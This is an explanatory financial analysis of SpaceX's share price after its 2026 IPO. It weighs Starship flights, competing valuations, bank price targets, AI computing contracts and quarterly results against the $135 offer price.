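Starship matters to SpaceX's value because many of the company's plans need a very large number of cheap launches. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein expected 3,543 Starship launches in 2031, almost ten a day, according to Redmond. About nine in ten would carry parts of Musk's proposed orbital data centres. As of July 2026, no Starship had reached orbit.

The 13th test flight was to be the first since the IPO. On the previous flight, in May, the rocket's first-stage booster had crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, closed its investigation and cleared SpaceX to fly again on Monday, July 13.

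SpaceX tried to launch Starship on Thursday, July 16. The onboard computer stopped the launch at the last second after four of the booster's 33 Raptor engines failed to start properly, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). Musk said SpaceX would replace two engines and probably try again early the next week.

The failed launch attempt cannot explain that day's close of $131.11, the first below $135, or the first dip below that price on July 15. The launch window opened at 6:45 p.m. Eastern time, after regular Nasdaq trading had ended at 4 p.m. Some investors may have sold beforehand because they feared a failure, but the only official news about the flight that week had been the permission to launch.

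The delay could have contributed to the 5.4% fall on Friday, July 17, the first trading day after it, which took about $94 billion off SpaceX's market value. That was a very large loss for a delay that Musk then expected to last a few days, but investors may have seen the engine trouble as a sign of deeper problems with Starship. However, the shares had already fallen every day that week, and investors were also worried about the bond market.

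Starship flew after the market closed on Friday, July 24, following the engine repairs and a day's delay for low cloud. Spaceflight Now gives the launch time as 5:51 p.m. Eastern, while Xinhua's *SpaceX completes Starship's 13th flight test* (2026) gives 5:52 p.m. Central, about an hour later. Central time is more likely, since the launch site in Texas is in that zone and the earlier window had opened at about the same local time.

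The flight mostly succeeded. All 33 booster engines worked at liftoff. The upper stage released 20 new Starlink satellites, restarted an engine in space and splashed down gently in the Indian Ocean, staying intact afterward for the first time. The flight was suborbital, so the satellites burned up on the way down, as planned. But only five of the 13 engines the booster needed for landing appeared to be running at the end, and it hit the water too fast. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Nails Test Objectives For Starship-Super Heavy Flight 13* (2026) judged the test a success.

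The shares had closed at $115.07 before the launch, and on Monday, July 27, they fell another 1.4% to $113.50. If the failed attempt had caused most of the July 17 loss, a good flight might have won some of it back. However, the booster's hard landing may have disappointed some investors, and others may have expected success all along.

### Good news, bad news and the share price

A fall is easy to explain afterwards by picking out bad news that came just before it, so the table also includes good news from July. It shows the change in SpaceX's share price on the day of each event, or on the next trading day for the two evening events.

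| News | Likely effect | Change in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| July 1: Treasury yields rise after the Fed chair speaks | Bad | −7.8% |
| July 7: SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100 and banks publish high price targets | Good | −6.8% |
| July 13: Regulator clears Starship to fly | Good | −4.2% |
| July 14: Inflation figures make a July rate rise less likely | Good | −2.2% |
| July 16, evening: Starship launch fails to go ahead | Bad | −5.4% |
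| July 23: Government auditors warn of major challenges for Starship | Bad | +2.6% |
| July 24, evening: Starship flight mostly succeeds | Good | −1.4% |

The shares fell after all four pieces of good news and rose only on a day of bad news. The bad news was that auditors at the US Government Accountability Office had called SpaceX's progress on handling super-cold fuel in space a top risk to its work on a Moon lander for NASA.

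The selection is small, and investors may have expected some of this news. Still, the pattern fits a steady surplus of sellers better than a series of reactions to events. This favours the explanations based on trading motives, even though their supporters offered the least evidence. A single match between news and price also proves little. SpaceX shares fell on 17 of July's 22 trading days, so an event on a randomly chosen day had a 77% chance of coinciding with a fall.

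## Was $135 too high a price for the company?

Two detailed independent valuations put SpaceX well below $135 a share, while every price target from the banks that sold the shares was well above it. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specialises in valuing companies, estimated about $100 a share in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, shortly before the IPO. *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written for the investment research company Morningstar, estimated $63.

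Some of these analysts began with enterprise value, which is what a company's businesses are worth regardless of how they are financed. Adding cash and subtracting debt gives equity value, the part that belongs to shareholders. Equity value per share is the figure to compare with the offer price. For SpaceX, enterprise value and equity value are close, because the IPO cash comes to about $6.50 a share and the company's other cash and debts nearly cancel out.

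### Damodaran's valuation

Damodaran valued the launch business, Starlink and AI separately. For each, he estimated its eventual revenue, what share of it would be operating profit, and how much SpaceX would have to invest to reach that revenue. He used these estimates to forecast the cash each business would produce, then discounted that cash at 8.37% a year at first and 8.25% later.

The prospectus led him to double his target for yearly AI revenue, from $80 billion to $160 billion, because SpaceX's interest in Cursor suggested that it wanted to sell AI to businesses. But he cut the expected profit margin on that revenue from 45% to 25%, since he thought competition and the cost of running AI models would hold profits down. Together, these changes raise target operating profit from AI only from $36 billion to $40 billion a year, and SpaceX has to invest more to reach it.

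He also raised the margin for launches from 40% to 45%, left Starlink's at 60%, and assumed slower growth in the next few years. His estimate of enterprise value rose from $1.21 trillion to $1.22 trillion. Adding the $75 billion from the main share sale brought equity value to about $1.3 trillion, or $100 a share. His share count includes the 1.3 billion shares that Musk has not yet earned. Without them, the result would be about $110, still below the offer price.

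Damodaran accepted that other investors might reasonably value SpaceX at $3 trillion or $500 billion. He worried most that the company would overestimate the AI market and keep spending on it, and that Musk's voting control would prevent other shareholders from intervening.

### Morningstar's three scenarios

In *SpaceX*, Morningstar first estimated the company's enterprise value at $780 billion, made up of $611 billion for launches and Starlink and $170 billion for AI. University of Maryland (2026) described the $780 billion as the value of launches and satellite internet alone, but it includes AI.

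The AI figure is an average of three scenarios, weighted by how likely the analysts thought each one was. The scenarios differ mainly in whether data centres in orbit succeed. Solar power is free and almost constant there, but SpaceX would have to shield the chips from radiation and get rid of their heat. The June 8 report by Owens and colleagues gives a value per share for each scenario:

| Scenario | Outcome for orbital data centres | Chance | AI revenue in 2035 | Value per share |
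|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Cheaper to run than those on Earth, with a fifth of AI computing capacity by 2040 | 7% | $253 billion | $154 |
| Minimum viable product | They work for some uses, with about 4% of capacity | 50% | $75 billion | $70 |
| No go | No advantage, and SpaceX gives up around 2028 | 43% | $8 billion | $41 |

The shares of computing capacity exclude Russia and China. Multiplying each value per share by its probability gives $10.78, $35.00 and $17.63, for a total of about $63.

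All three scenarios, even the worst, assume a lot of progress. In each, SpaceX flies Starship 340 times in 2035, nearly once a day, and has largely solved how to reuse it. Morningstar gave no value to more distant projects, such as a city on Mars, because it had not tried to forecast them.

Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* also works out what an investor would have to believe for $135 to be a fair price. The "no go" scenario would have to be impossible, and the best case would need a 77% chance instead of 7%. If failure remained possible, the best case would have to be even more likely, with a chance of about 83% if the worst case were the only alternative.

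The 7% is a judgement, since nobody has run a commercial data centre in orbit and so there is no record to calculate the odds from. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the worst scenario to the best would add about $11 to the value of a share. An investor who thought Morningstar far too cautious could give the best case a 37% chance and still value the shares at less than $100 each.

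### How the estimates compare

The table lists the estimates by value per share. It uses the analysts' own per-share figures where they published them, and otherwise divides their valuations of the company by 13.16 billion shares.

| Estimate | Whole company | Kind of value | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, first estimate | $780 billion | Enterprise | About $59 |
| Owens and colleagues, June 8 | About $830 billion | Equity | $63 |
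| Damodaran | About $1.3 trillion | Equity | About $100 |
| Offer price | $1.77 trillion | Equity | $135 |
| Owens and colleagues, best case | $1.97 trillion | Probably enterprise | $154 |
| Banks' median price target | $2.96 trillion | Equity | $225 |

Adding SpaceX's cash and subtracting its debt would bring Morningstar's first estimate to about $65 a share, close to its later estimate of $63. The best case is probably an enterprise value too, because $154 times 13.16 billion shares is $2.03 trillion, slightly more than the published total.

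Morningstar was more optimistic than Damodaran about Starlink's operating margin, which it thought could exceed 75%, compared with his 60%. It expected Starlink's revenue to reach about $80 billion by 2035, seven times as much as in 2025. It was more cautious about launches, where it assumed a 20% margin, compared with his 45%. Part of that gap comes from accounting, because Damodaran treats research spending as an investment rather than a running cost.

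The bigger disagreement was over AI. Morningstar's three scenarios gave a weighted average of about $59 billion in AI revenue in 2035, while Damodaran's long-run target was $160 billion. Morningstar also used a higher discount rate, 9.3% compared with 8.37%, which makes a profit 20 years away worth about 16% less today.

Owens and colleagues also calculated that the offer price valued SpaceX at about 94 times its yearly revenue, compared with 22 times for Meta and 18 times for Amazon when those companies went public. Damodaran considered this a weak reason to avoid the shares, because young companies often have little revenue and large losses, and an investor who rejects them all will never own a fast-growing one.

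Their estimate of the profits SpaceX would need is harder to dismiss. SpaceX pays no dividends, so an investor who wants a return of 9.3% a year needs the company's value to grow from $1.75 trillion to about $4.3 trillion by 2035. To be worth that much, it would need a yearly operating profit of $142 billion to $284 billion, depending on what multiple of its yearly earnings investors would then pay. Morningstar forecasts $80 billion in its most likely scenario.

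### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX gave investors a much larger number to think about. In its prospectus it estimated a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion a year, which it called the largest in human history. The Star (2026) defines this as the most revenue a company could make if it won every customer in a market. It is not a forecast of sales. The breakdown below combines figures from The Star and Fortune (2026):

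| Market | SpaceX's estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $0.37 trillion | 1% |
| Starlink broadband | $0.87 trillion | 3% |
| Starlink mobile | $0.74 trillion | 3% |
| AI for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Other AI, including consumer subscriptions | About $1.4 trillion | 5% |

Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that AI makes up 93% of the total market SpaceX estimated for its businesses. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of only $3.2 billion in 2025, about 0.01% of the estimated AI market.

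Damodaran thought the estimate bordered on fantasy. SpaceX had not explained the AI figure in detail, and he guessed that it included most of the operating expenses of every business in the world. He estimated that businesses might spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI products and services. He made some allowance for the bankers, because almost any business could use AI agents and inflated market estimates were already common in Silicon Valley. Uber estimated its market at $5.7 trillion in its 2019 prospectus, and Airbnb estimated its own at $3.4 trillion a year later.

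The Starlink figures drew objections too. Morningstar pointed out that SpaceX's $1.6 trillion estimate of the market was at least as much as the world outside Russia and China already spent on all mobile and broadband services. Starlink works best where people live far apart, and it has too little radio spectrum to serve crowded cities well. Morningstar estimated that the markets where Starlink could realistically compete would be worth about $190 billion by 2035, about an eighth of SpaceX's figure.

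Another objection, made by the newsletter capefearadvisors in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, was that winning even a defensible share of these markets would take several times as much capital as the IPO and SpaceX's disclosed commitments combined. A huge market doesn't make the stock valuable if the company has to keep borrowing or issuing shares to reach its customers.

### The supporters' case

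Supporters could point to two sources of money that already existed, Starlink and the rental of AI computing capacity.

Starlink's growth and profits are the least disputed part of the case for the $135 price, and even Morningstar thought they had proved the business model. But Morningstar valued launches and Starlink together at about $40 a share, less than a third of the offer price. In 2025, Starlink's operating profit covered only a little over two-thirds of the losses from AI.

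The computing contracts were newer and larger. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for access to about 325,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run many AI models. SpaceX signed a second contract, with Google, in June, a week before trading began. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs and related equipment from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Next Web. That is more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic pays, perhaps because the chips or the other equipment differ.

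Together the contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025. Fortune (2026) suggested they might help explain the $1.8 trillion valuation, since orbital data centres and a Mars colony were probably years away.

Over their full terms, the Anthropic contract is worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and the Google contract about $30 billion. But either side can end either contract on 90 days' notice, though in Google's case only after December 31, 2026, as Verdict reported. Google could leave earlier if SpaceX failed to deliver the promised GPUs by September 30 and missed a one-month grace period. Once both notice clauses apply, SpaceX can be sure of only about three months' rent at any time, or $6.5 billion.

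Even the full $75 billion comes to $5.70 a share, before SpaceX pays for chips, power and staff. So the contracts support a $135 price only if they lead to a lasting business. Google called its contract "bridge capacity" to meet a surge in demand, which suggests it expected to need SpaceX's GPUs for a limited time.

Morningstar had already allowed for rentals on about this scale. In all three of its scenarios, AI revenue is $22 billion to $25 billion in 2027. In the "no go" scenario it falls to $9 billion by 2030, after the contracts end, while in the best case it grows more than tenfold by 2035. Supporters and critics could therefore agree on the next two years and still disagree about most of the share price.

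Results since the IPO have somewhat strengthened the supporters' case. Morningstar had cut its estimate to $62 when SpaceX decided to buy Cursor, though it raised its best case to $169. In October, Owens (2026) raised the main estimate to $70 in *SpaceX Earnings* because SpaceX was building and renting out data centres so successfully. He still thought the shares were worth only about half their market price, and he doubted that demand for computing would exceed supply forever.

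### The banks' price targets

Of the 23 banks that handled the IPO, 17 published a price target in early July. Tully reported that the lowest was Stifel's $190 and the highest Raymond James's $800, with a median of $225. Five banks gave neither a target nor a rating, and William Blair recommended the shares without naming a price.

Fourteen of the 17 price targets were between $200 and $250, and four banks, including JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank, chose exactly $225. The range looks wide because of two higher targets. Raymond James forecast $800, apparently for 2031, although price targets normally cover the next 12 to 18 months. Morgan Stanley had the next highest target, at $300.

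All 17 price targets were higher than Morningstar's best case. A price target is a forecast of a share's future price, not an estimate of its value today, but that difference explains little of the gap. A target of $225 is still worth about $206 when discounted for one year at Morningstar's rate of 9.3%.

Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, thought the banks' analysts had influenced one another. "It all looks pretty mechanical," he told Tully. In his view, each had taken the current price and added a large increase similar to the others', because nobody knew where SpaceX was heading.

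The targets are close together, which supports him. Damodaran thought reasonable people could differ by a factor of six over SpaceX's value, so analysts working independently would probably have produced a wider spread. However, most banks published at about the same time, which limited their chances to copy one another's final numbers. They may instead have started from the same $160 share price and added the gain that usually goes with a buy recommendation, which would also produce similar targets, no more informative than copied ones.

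Tully found the optimism unsurprising, since the banks had just sold the shares to their own clients. The banks had earned about $500 million in fees, and five of them, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, handled roughly 85% of the shares. An analyst who called $135 too high would have been telling the bank's clients that it had sold them a bad investment. The fees did not depend on the July targets, because SpaceX had already agreed to pay them, but a company with such large plans was likely to need banks again. The analysts therefore had a motive for optimism, but this does not prove that any of them wrote something they did not believe.

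Tully's article includes no reply from the banks. In August, Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas came closest to defending the offer price. He valued each part of SpaceX separately and thought investors were treating its AI business as almost worthless, according to The Motley Fool's *Analyst to SpaceX Investors* (2026). He thought the shares could double within a year, or even quadruple.

His argument that investors were getting AI almost for nothing holds only if launches and Starlink were worth nearly as much as the share price, then around $140. But on Morningstar's figures, those businesses and SpaceX's net cash were worth about $46 a share, so investors were paying more than $90 for AI and other future projects.

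Tully also calculated the profits SpaceX would need to justify the median target of $225 a share. At that price the company would be worth about $3 trillion, and investors who bought in would want further gains. If the shares then rose by about 10% a year, SpaceX would be worth roughly $6 trillion by 2034. At the average price-to-earnings ratio of the seven largest technology companies, that value would require profits of about $200 billion a year.

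### What the share price can settle

Judged by what investors were willing to pay, $135 was too low in June, when the first buyers on the exchange paid $150, and too high by the second half of July. Whether SpaceX's future profits will justify the price depends on events in the 2030s, and a month of trading is little evidence about those.

Damodaran treated these questions separately. He thought the shares were too expensive for a long-term investor, but he would not have been surprised if they jumped after the IPO, and he had no plans to bet against them. Morningstar also thought they might reach $154 in the short term. Both were right about the early rise, which shows some understanding of how investors behave but not that either had valued the company correctly.

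The lowest close in July, $108.37, was still above Damodaran's estimate of $100 and 72% above Morningstar's $63, so the fall did not confirm either estimate. It made the banks' targets look badly timed, since the median target was now more than twice the market price. But those forecasts run until at least July 2027, so a fall in their first month could not prove them wrong.

The later recovery is another reason for caution. Morningstar's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Class A SPCX* listed a price of $139.87 in late August, and the shares were again at about $140 on October 20. If the fall below $135 proved the critics right, the recovery would have to prove them wrong. Morningstar thought the shares overvalued at both prices, and it does not expect to know before 2028 whether SpaceX can reuse Starship rapidly or make orbital data centres profitable.

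## How did the shares perform after July?

SpaceX shares reached their lowest close, $108.27, on August 5. They rose back above the $135 offer price later that month and had climbed to $171.92 by October 6. On October 30 they closed below the offer price again, and they crossed it several more times over the next five weeks. On Friday, December 4, they closed at $132.01, 2.2% below the offer price.

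SpaceX published two sets of quarterly results in that time. Both beat analysts' forecasts, but the shares fell 13.6% the day after the first and rose 7.8% the day after the second.

| Date | Close | Compared with $135 | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4 | $125.33 | −7.2% | Second-quarter results that evening |
| August 5 | $108.27 | −19.8% | Lowest close |
| August 31 | $143.69 | +6.4% | End of month |
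| September 30 | $150.86 | +11.7% | End of month |
| October 6 | $171.92 | +27.3% | Early-October high |
| October 20 | $147.79 | +9.5% | Third-quarter results that evening |
| October 21 | About $159.30 | +18.0% | First day after the results |
| October 22 | $144.75 | +7.2% | Second day after the results |
| October 30 | $134.72 | −0.2% | Below the offer price again |
| November 5 | $123.62 | −8.4% | Sell-off in AI shares |
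| November 10 | $143.09 | +6.0% | Rebound |
| December 3 | $138.74 | +2.8% | |
| December 4 | $132.01 | −2.2% | Another fall in AI shares |

### The second-quarter results

On July 20 SpaceX (2026) announced that it would publish its first results as a listed company on August 4, after the market closed. The shares gained 9.4% that day before the results came out, to $125.33, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, which implies a close of about $114.60 the day before. They had risen nearly 16% in two trading days, from $108.37 on July 31.

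Revenue for April to June was $7.81 billion, 92% more than a year earlier and about $0.9 billion more than analysts had forecast. Connectivity brought in $4.29 billion, AI $2.56 billion and Space $0.96 billion. AI revenue had more than tripled in a year, mostly because of the contracts to rent computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots* (Gerut, 2026).

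The net loss was $541 million, about half the loss of a year earlier. Analysts had expected a loss of $2.12 billion, according to *SpaceX postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global (Patra and Kapadia, 2026).

Musk also raised his own forecast, telling analysts that SpaceX now expected revenue of $1 trillion in 2030, a year earlier than before. Gerut described this as tenfold growth, which is right if SpaceX first reaches its target of $100 billion a year by December. The forecast is about 32 times the second quarter's annualized revenue of $31 billion.

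The shares fell by 5% to 8% in trading after the market closed, and by 13.6% over the following day.

### Why good results lowered the price

SpaceX had spent far more than investors expected. Its capital spending in the quarter was $18.4 billion, including $15.8 billion on AI. The forecast had been $13.2 billion, and first-quarter spending was $10.1 billion. Revenue was $0.9 billion above forecast, much less than the $5.2 billion overshoot in capital spending.

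Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, the S&P Global unit that collects analysts' forecasts, told Gerut that the shares fell because AI capital spending was more than double what analysts expected. Her unit's published figures show a smaller gap. Patra and Kapadia report that spending was 47.5% above forecasts, which means analysts had expected about $10.7 billion. AI spending was about double the first quarter's $7.7 billion, so Otto may have been making that comparison.

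The small loss did not reassure investors much, because SpaceX had not yet deducted most of this spending from its profits. When a company buys a data centre, it spreads the cost over the years in which it expects to use the building and equipment. Each year's portion is called depreciation. In the second quarter, SpaceX's AI business spent $15.8 billion but recorded only $1.9 billion in depreciation and similar charges, according to Equibles' *SPCX · Space Exploration Technologies Corp*. Most of the cost will reduce profits in later years, although SpaceX has already paid out much of the cash.

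The effect of heavy spending on a share price depends on how much investors expect the spending to earn. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that will earn cash worth $15 billion today, it becomes $5 billion more valuable, but if that cash is worth only $6 billion today, the company loses $4 billion of value. Otto told Axios that investors were increasingly worried that AI infrastructure would not earn enough to justify the cash it needed. An investor who believes that will treat extra spending as bad news, even when revenue is growing fast.

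Investors also sold Alphabet and Tesla shares that season over high spending, but rewarded Microsoft and Amazon, whose revenue growth had sped up and whose order backlogs were very large, according to Gerut. SpaceX had fast-growing revenue and a $47.5 billion backlog too, so it isn't obvious why investors treated it like Alphabet and Tesla.

The extra spending also looks too small to explain the whole fall. The shares lost $17.06 on August 5, which cut the company's value by about $225 billion, 43 times the amount by which spending had exceeded forecasts. Investors may also have been thinking about spending in future years. At the second quarter's pace, SpaceX would spend $73.5 billion a year, compared with the $48.7 billion analysts had expected before the results, according to *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But SpaceX would have to exceed that forecast by the same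 amount every year for about nine years, and earn nothing from the extra spending, to lose $225 billion.

Two other factors probably contributed. The shares had just risen nearly 16%, so some investors had bought in the hope of a jump after the results and had reason to sell when it did not come. Insiders would also be allowed to sell more than 900 million shares from August 6, which gave other holders a reason to sell first.

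The wider market contributed little to the fall. The S&P 500 fell 0.17% that day and the Nasdaq composite 0.83%, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Aug. 5* (2026). The same article attributed the fall in SpaceX shares to "widening losses" as well as capital spending, but the company's net loss was smaller than both the $1 billion loss a year earlier and the $4.3 billion loss in the first quarter.

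### The lowest close

Reports of how far the shares fell on August 5 range from 13% to 19%. The Motley Fool reported a closing price of $108.27, down 13.61%, which is consistent with the previous close of $125.33. Patra and Kapadia rounded the fall to 14%.

The 19% figure comes from *SpaceX stock tumbles as earnings reveal 'enormous price of growth'* (Rogers, 2026), which appeared early on Wednesday, hours before the close. A fall of 19% would have taken the price to about $101.50, but the lowest price listed in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* up to December 4 is $104.83. Rogers probably used a price from before the exchange opened, which daily price records usually leave out.

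Investors bid the shares up before the results, then sold them back down to $108.27 at the August 5 close, ten cents below the July 31 close of $108.37.

As of November 6, the lowest close since the listing was still $108.27, according to Equibles. No price reported between then and December 4 came close to it. The $104.83 low is undated but most likely also came in the first week of August.

### The recovery in August

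The shares regained the offer price within weeks. They closed August at $143.69, up 33% from the low, according to the monthly prices in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*.

The shares therefore first closed back above $135 between August 6 and August 31, probably around the middle of the month. On August 14, Patra and Kapadia were already describing a rebound, which they linked to the August 6 share release not leading to the heavy insider selling that many had feared.

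Analysts had also become more optimistic about the business. After the results, they raised their average forecast for SpaceX's 2026 revenue by 14.3%, to $45.9 billion, and predicted a $3.1 billion profit for the year instead of a $1.5 billion loss. Most of the extra revenue was in AI. They also raised their forecast for the year's AI capital spending, which had worried investors on August 5, by 39.3%, but they expected the spending to bring in more revenue than they had previously thought.

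Those new forecasts could explain a gradual recovery, as investors took longer to digest the results than to react to them. Relief about insider selling fits the timing just as well. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley also made his case for the shares that month, and the August 12 inflation figures eased fears of a rate rise. Because all this good news came within two weeks, its separate effects can't be determined from the share price.

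SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 and paid in shares. This largely explains why the total number of SpaceX shares rose from 13.18 billion in the summer to 13.58 billion in November.

### September and early October

The shares moved less in September. They were near $150 early in the month, closed at $148.36 on September 23 and ended the month at $150.86, up 5% from the end of August. Investors who had bought at the $150 opening price were roughly breaking even.

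The shares then rose 16% in three trading days. They gained 7.35% on Friday, October 2, to close at $158.96, according to Equibles, and reached $171.92 on Tuesday, October 6, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026). That was slightly above the June 30 close of $170.86. Investors who had bought at the $135 offer price were up 27%, and those who had bought at the first day's close of $160.95 were back in profit. Anyone who had bought at the June peak of $225.64 was still down 24%.

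It is unclear what set off this rise. One possible reason is Starship's 14th test flight. Starship had never reached orbit before the summer, but on this flight it did, and it released 26 working new V3 Starlink satellites, according to *SPCX Sinks 17.8% as Spacex Stock Faces Spending Surge* (Morgan, 2026). SpaceX counted the satellites in its third-quarter figures, so the flight took place by the end of September. If investors were reacting to it, they took at least a day or two to do so.

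By October 20 the shares had fallen 14% from their October 6 close, to $147.79. Hedge funds were selling AI shares during that time. Goldman Sachs's clients sold more than they bought from a group of AI shares on each of the five trading days from October 8 to 14, reversing their net buying since early 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026).

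Existing owners sold at about 3.5 times the pace of new short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. Goldman's figures do not show whether SpaceX was in the group, so they are evidence about AI shares in general.

### The third-quarter results

SpaceX's results for July to September, published on October 20, were much stronger than those for the previous quarter. The company now called its AI business Super Intelligence and included Cursor in it.

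| | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.81 billion | $14.58 billion |
| Space revenue | $0.96 billion | $1.77 billion |
| Connectivity revenue | $4.29 billion | $5.25 billion |
| AI revenue | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| AI operating profit or loss | −$1.26 billion | +$0.43 billion |
| Net profit or loss | −$0.54 billion | +$4.40 billion |
| Capital spending | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |
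| AI capital spending | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

SpaceX's revenue was 161% higher than a year earlier and beat the forecast of $12.87 billion by 13%. AI revenue nearly tripled in three months, and AI became the largest of the company's three businesses. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent would account for about half of AI revenue. Google was not due to start paying rent until October.

AI also made an operating profit, after heavy losses in 2025 and a loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter.

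The net profit of $4.4 billion makes the quarter look better than the businesses' combined operating profit of $2.79 billion does. According to the accounts listed by Equibles, the difference came from about $0.2 billion in net interest income, $1.03 billion of other income outside SpaceX's normal operations, and a tax benefit of $0.39 billion. SpaceX cannot count on the other income or the tax benefit every quarter.

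SpaceX's capital spending was $5 billion higher than its revenue, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) reported. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $13.1 billion in cash, while its capital spending was $48.1 billion, according to Morgan. The company had to cover the $35 billion gap with money raised from investors and lenders. It still had almost $90 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

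SpaceX forecast capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, about twice as much as in the third. That would put its 2026 total at $83 billion to $88 billion, at least four times the 2025 total and slightly more than the most the IPO could have raised.

### Why investors liked these results better

In August investors sold the shares because of SpaceX's high capital spending. In October the company reported that spending had risen and forecast that it would double, but the shares rose 6.6% after hours, to $157.59, and closed the next day at about $159.30.

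One difference was that analysts already expected heavy spending, having raised their forecast for third-quarter AI capital spending by 55% after the August results. Investors therefore had less reason to sell when SpaceX reported spending $16.4 billion.

SpaceX's spending on long-lived assets also fell relative to its revenue, from $2.36 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.34 in the third. The company forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, according to the earnings summary in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*. That would be more than twice its third-quarter revenue and far more than its revenue for all of 2025.

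SpaceX's chief financial officer said new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. If so, even very fast spending would make sense, and the August fears about returns would have been mistaken. But rents could fall once other companies have built more data centres, and customers such as Anthropic can cancel at short notice.

SpaceX may also struggle to build as fast as it plans. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, up from 1.4 in June, and it expected to add 10 to 20 gigawatts in 2027. According to EconoTimes, Morgan Stanley forecast a total of just over 8 gigawatts by the end of that year, because it expected chips, electricity and financing to limit growth.

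The gain lasted one day. On October 22 the shares fell 9.14% to $144.75, about $3 below their price before the results. EconoTimes gave no reason for the reversal. SpaceX said in its full quarterly report, filed that day, that a committee was evaluating a combination with Tesla, the electric-car company that Musk also runs. Some shareholders may have sold for fear that a merger on poor terms would cost them money, but investors may already have known that a deal was possible.

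### Below $135 again

The shares recovered to $147.49 on October 23 and then lost 8.7% in a week. On Friday, October 30, they fell more than 5% in the first minutes of trading, to their lowest price since August, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*SpaceX股价下跌超过5%，跌至8月以来的最低点*, 2026). They closed that day at $134.72, which was 28 cents below the offer price and apparently their first close below it since August.

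At the start of the week, on October 26, SpaceX had announced a finance lease of about $40 billion for GPUs and related equipment. In a finance lease, another company buys the equipment and the user pays for most of its value over time, much like a loan. A company managed by the investment firm Apollo would buy the GPUs, and SpaceX expected delivery in the first half of 2027. The commitment was larger than the $25 billion bond sale that had worried investors in June.

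The timing makes the lease a plausible cause of the fall, but other technology shares were falling too. 每日经济新闻 also reported that Alphabet fell 12% that week and Amazon fell 5.6% on the Friday. According to EconoTimes, Goldman Sachs estimated that clients of its hedge-fund desk had sold about $20 billion of technology shares in the two weeks before October 26, close to the $23 billion they had sold during a similar episode in July.

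The sell-off worsened in November. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq composite fell 5.5% on Thursday, November 5. Reuters named three worries: how AI companies would pay for their data centres, whether the data centres would earn enough, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. SpaceX was exposed to all three. Its shares closed at $123.62, down 28% from their October 6 close.

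The shares rebounded 8.6% the next day to close at $134.27. That left them almost exactly where they had ended October, despite large swings during the week. Over the 20 trading days to November 6, they lost 17.4%, compared with 5.6% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, according to Equibles.

SpaceX shares had fallen three times as far as the market, but this was not necessarily the company's fault. Shares whose value depends on distant profits usually rise and fall more than the market, and investors were selling AI shares in particular. On June 22, by contrast, SpaceX had fallen largely on its own.

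By Tuesday, November 10, the shares were back up to $143.09. They traded as high as $147.60 on November 12 but closed that day at $139.94, according to EconoTimes. The next day Starship began its 15th test flight. SpaceX caught the upper stage with its launch tower after 14 orbits, an important step towards reusing the whole rocket, but the booster exploded.

The shares had fallen again by late November. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gave a price of $127.44 before the market opened on November 27. That was 9% below the November 12 close, despite the successful catch.

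### Early December

The shares recovered again and closed at $138.74 on Thursday, December 3. On Friday they opened at $136.11, fell as low as $130.69 and closed at $132.01, down 4.85%. They were again below the $135 offer price, nearly five months after first falling below it.

Shares in other companies that depend on AI spending fell more that day. The chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom each lost 7.8%, and Oracle, which builds data centres, lost 9.4%, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*. Investors traded about 72 million SpaceX shares, fewer than the recent daily average of 100 million. SpaceX's fall therefore looks like part of the wider one, with no rush to sell its shares in particular.

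Here is what the four buyers who each invested $10,000 in June had at that close, before trading costs and taxes:

| Bought at | Value on December 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $135 | $9,779 | 2.2% |
| Opening price, $150 | $8,801 | 12.0% |
| First close, $160.95 | $8,202 | 18.0% |
| Peak, $225.64 | $5,850 | 41.5% |

Someone who had invested the same amount at the lowest close, on August 5, had about $12,190.

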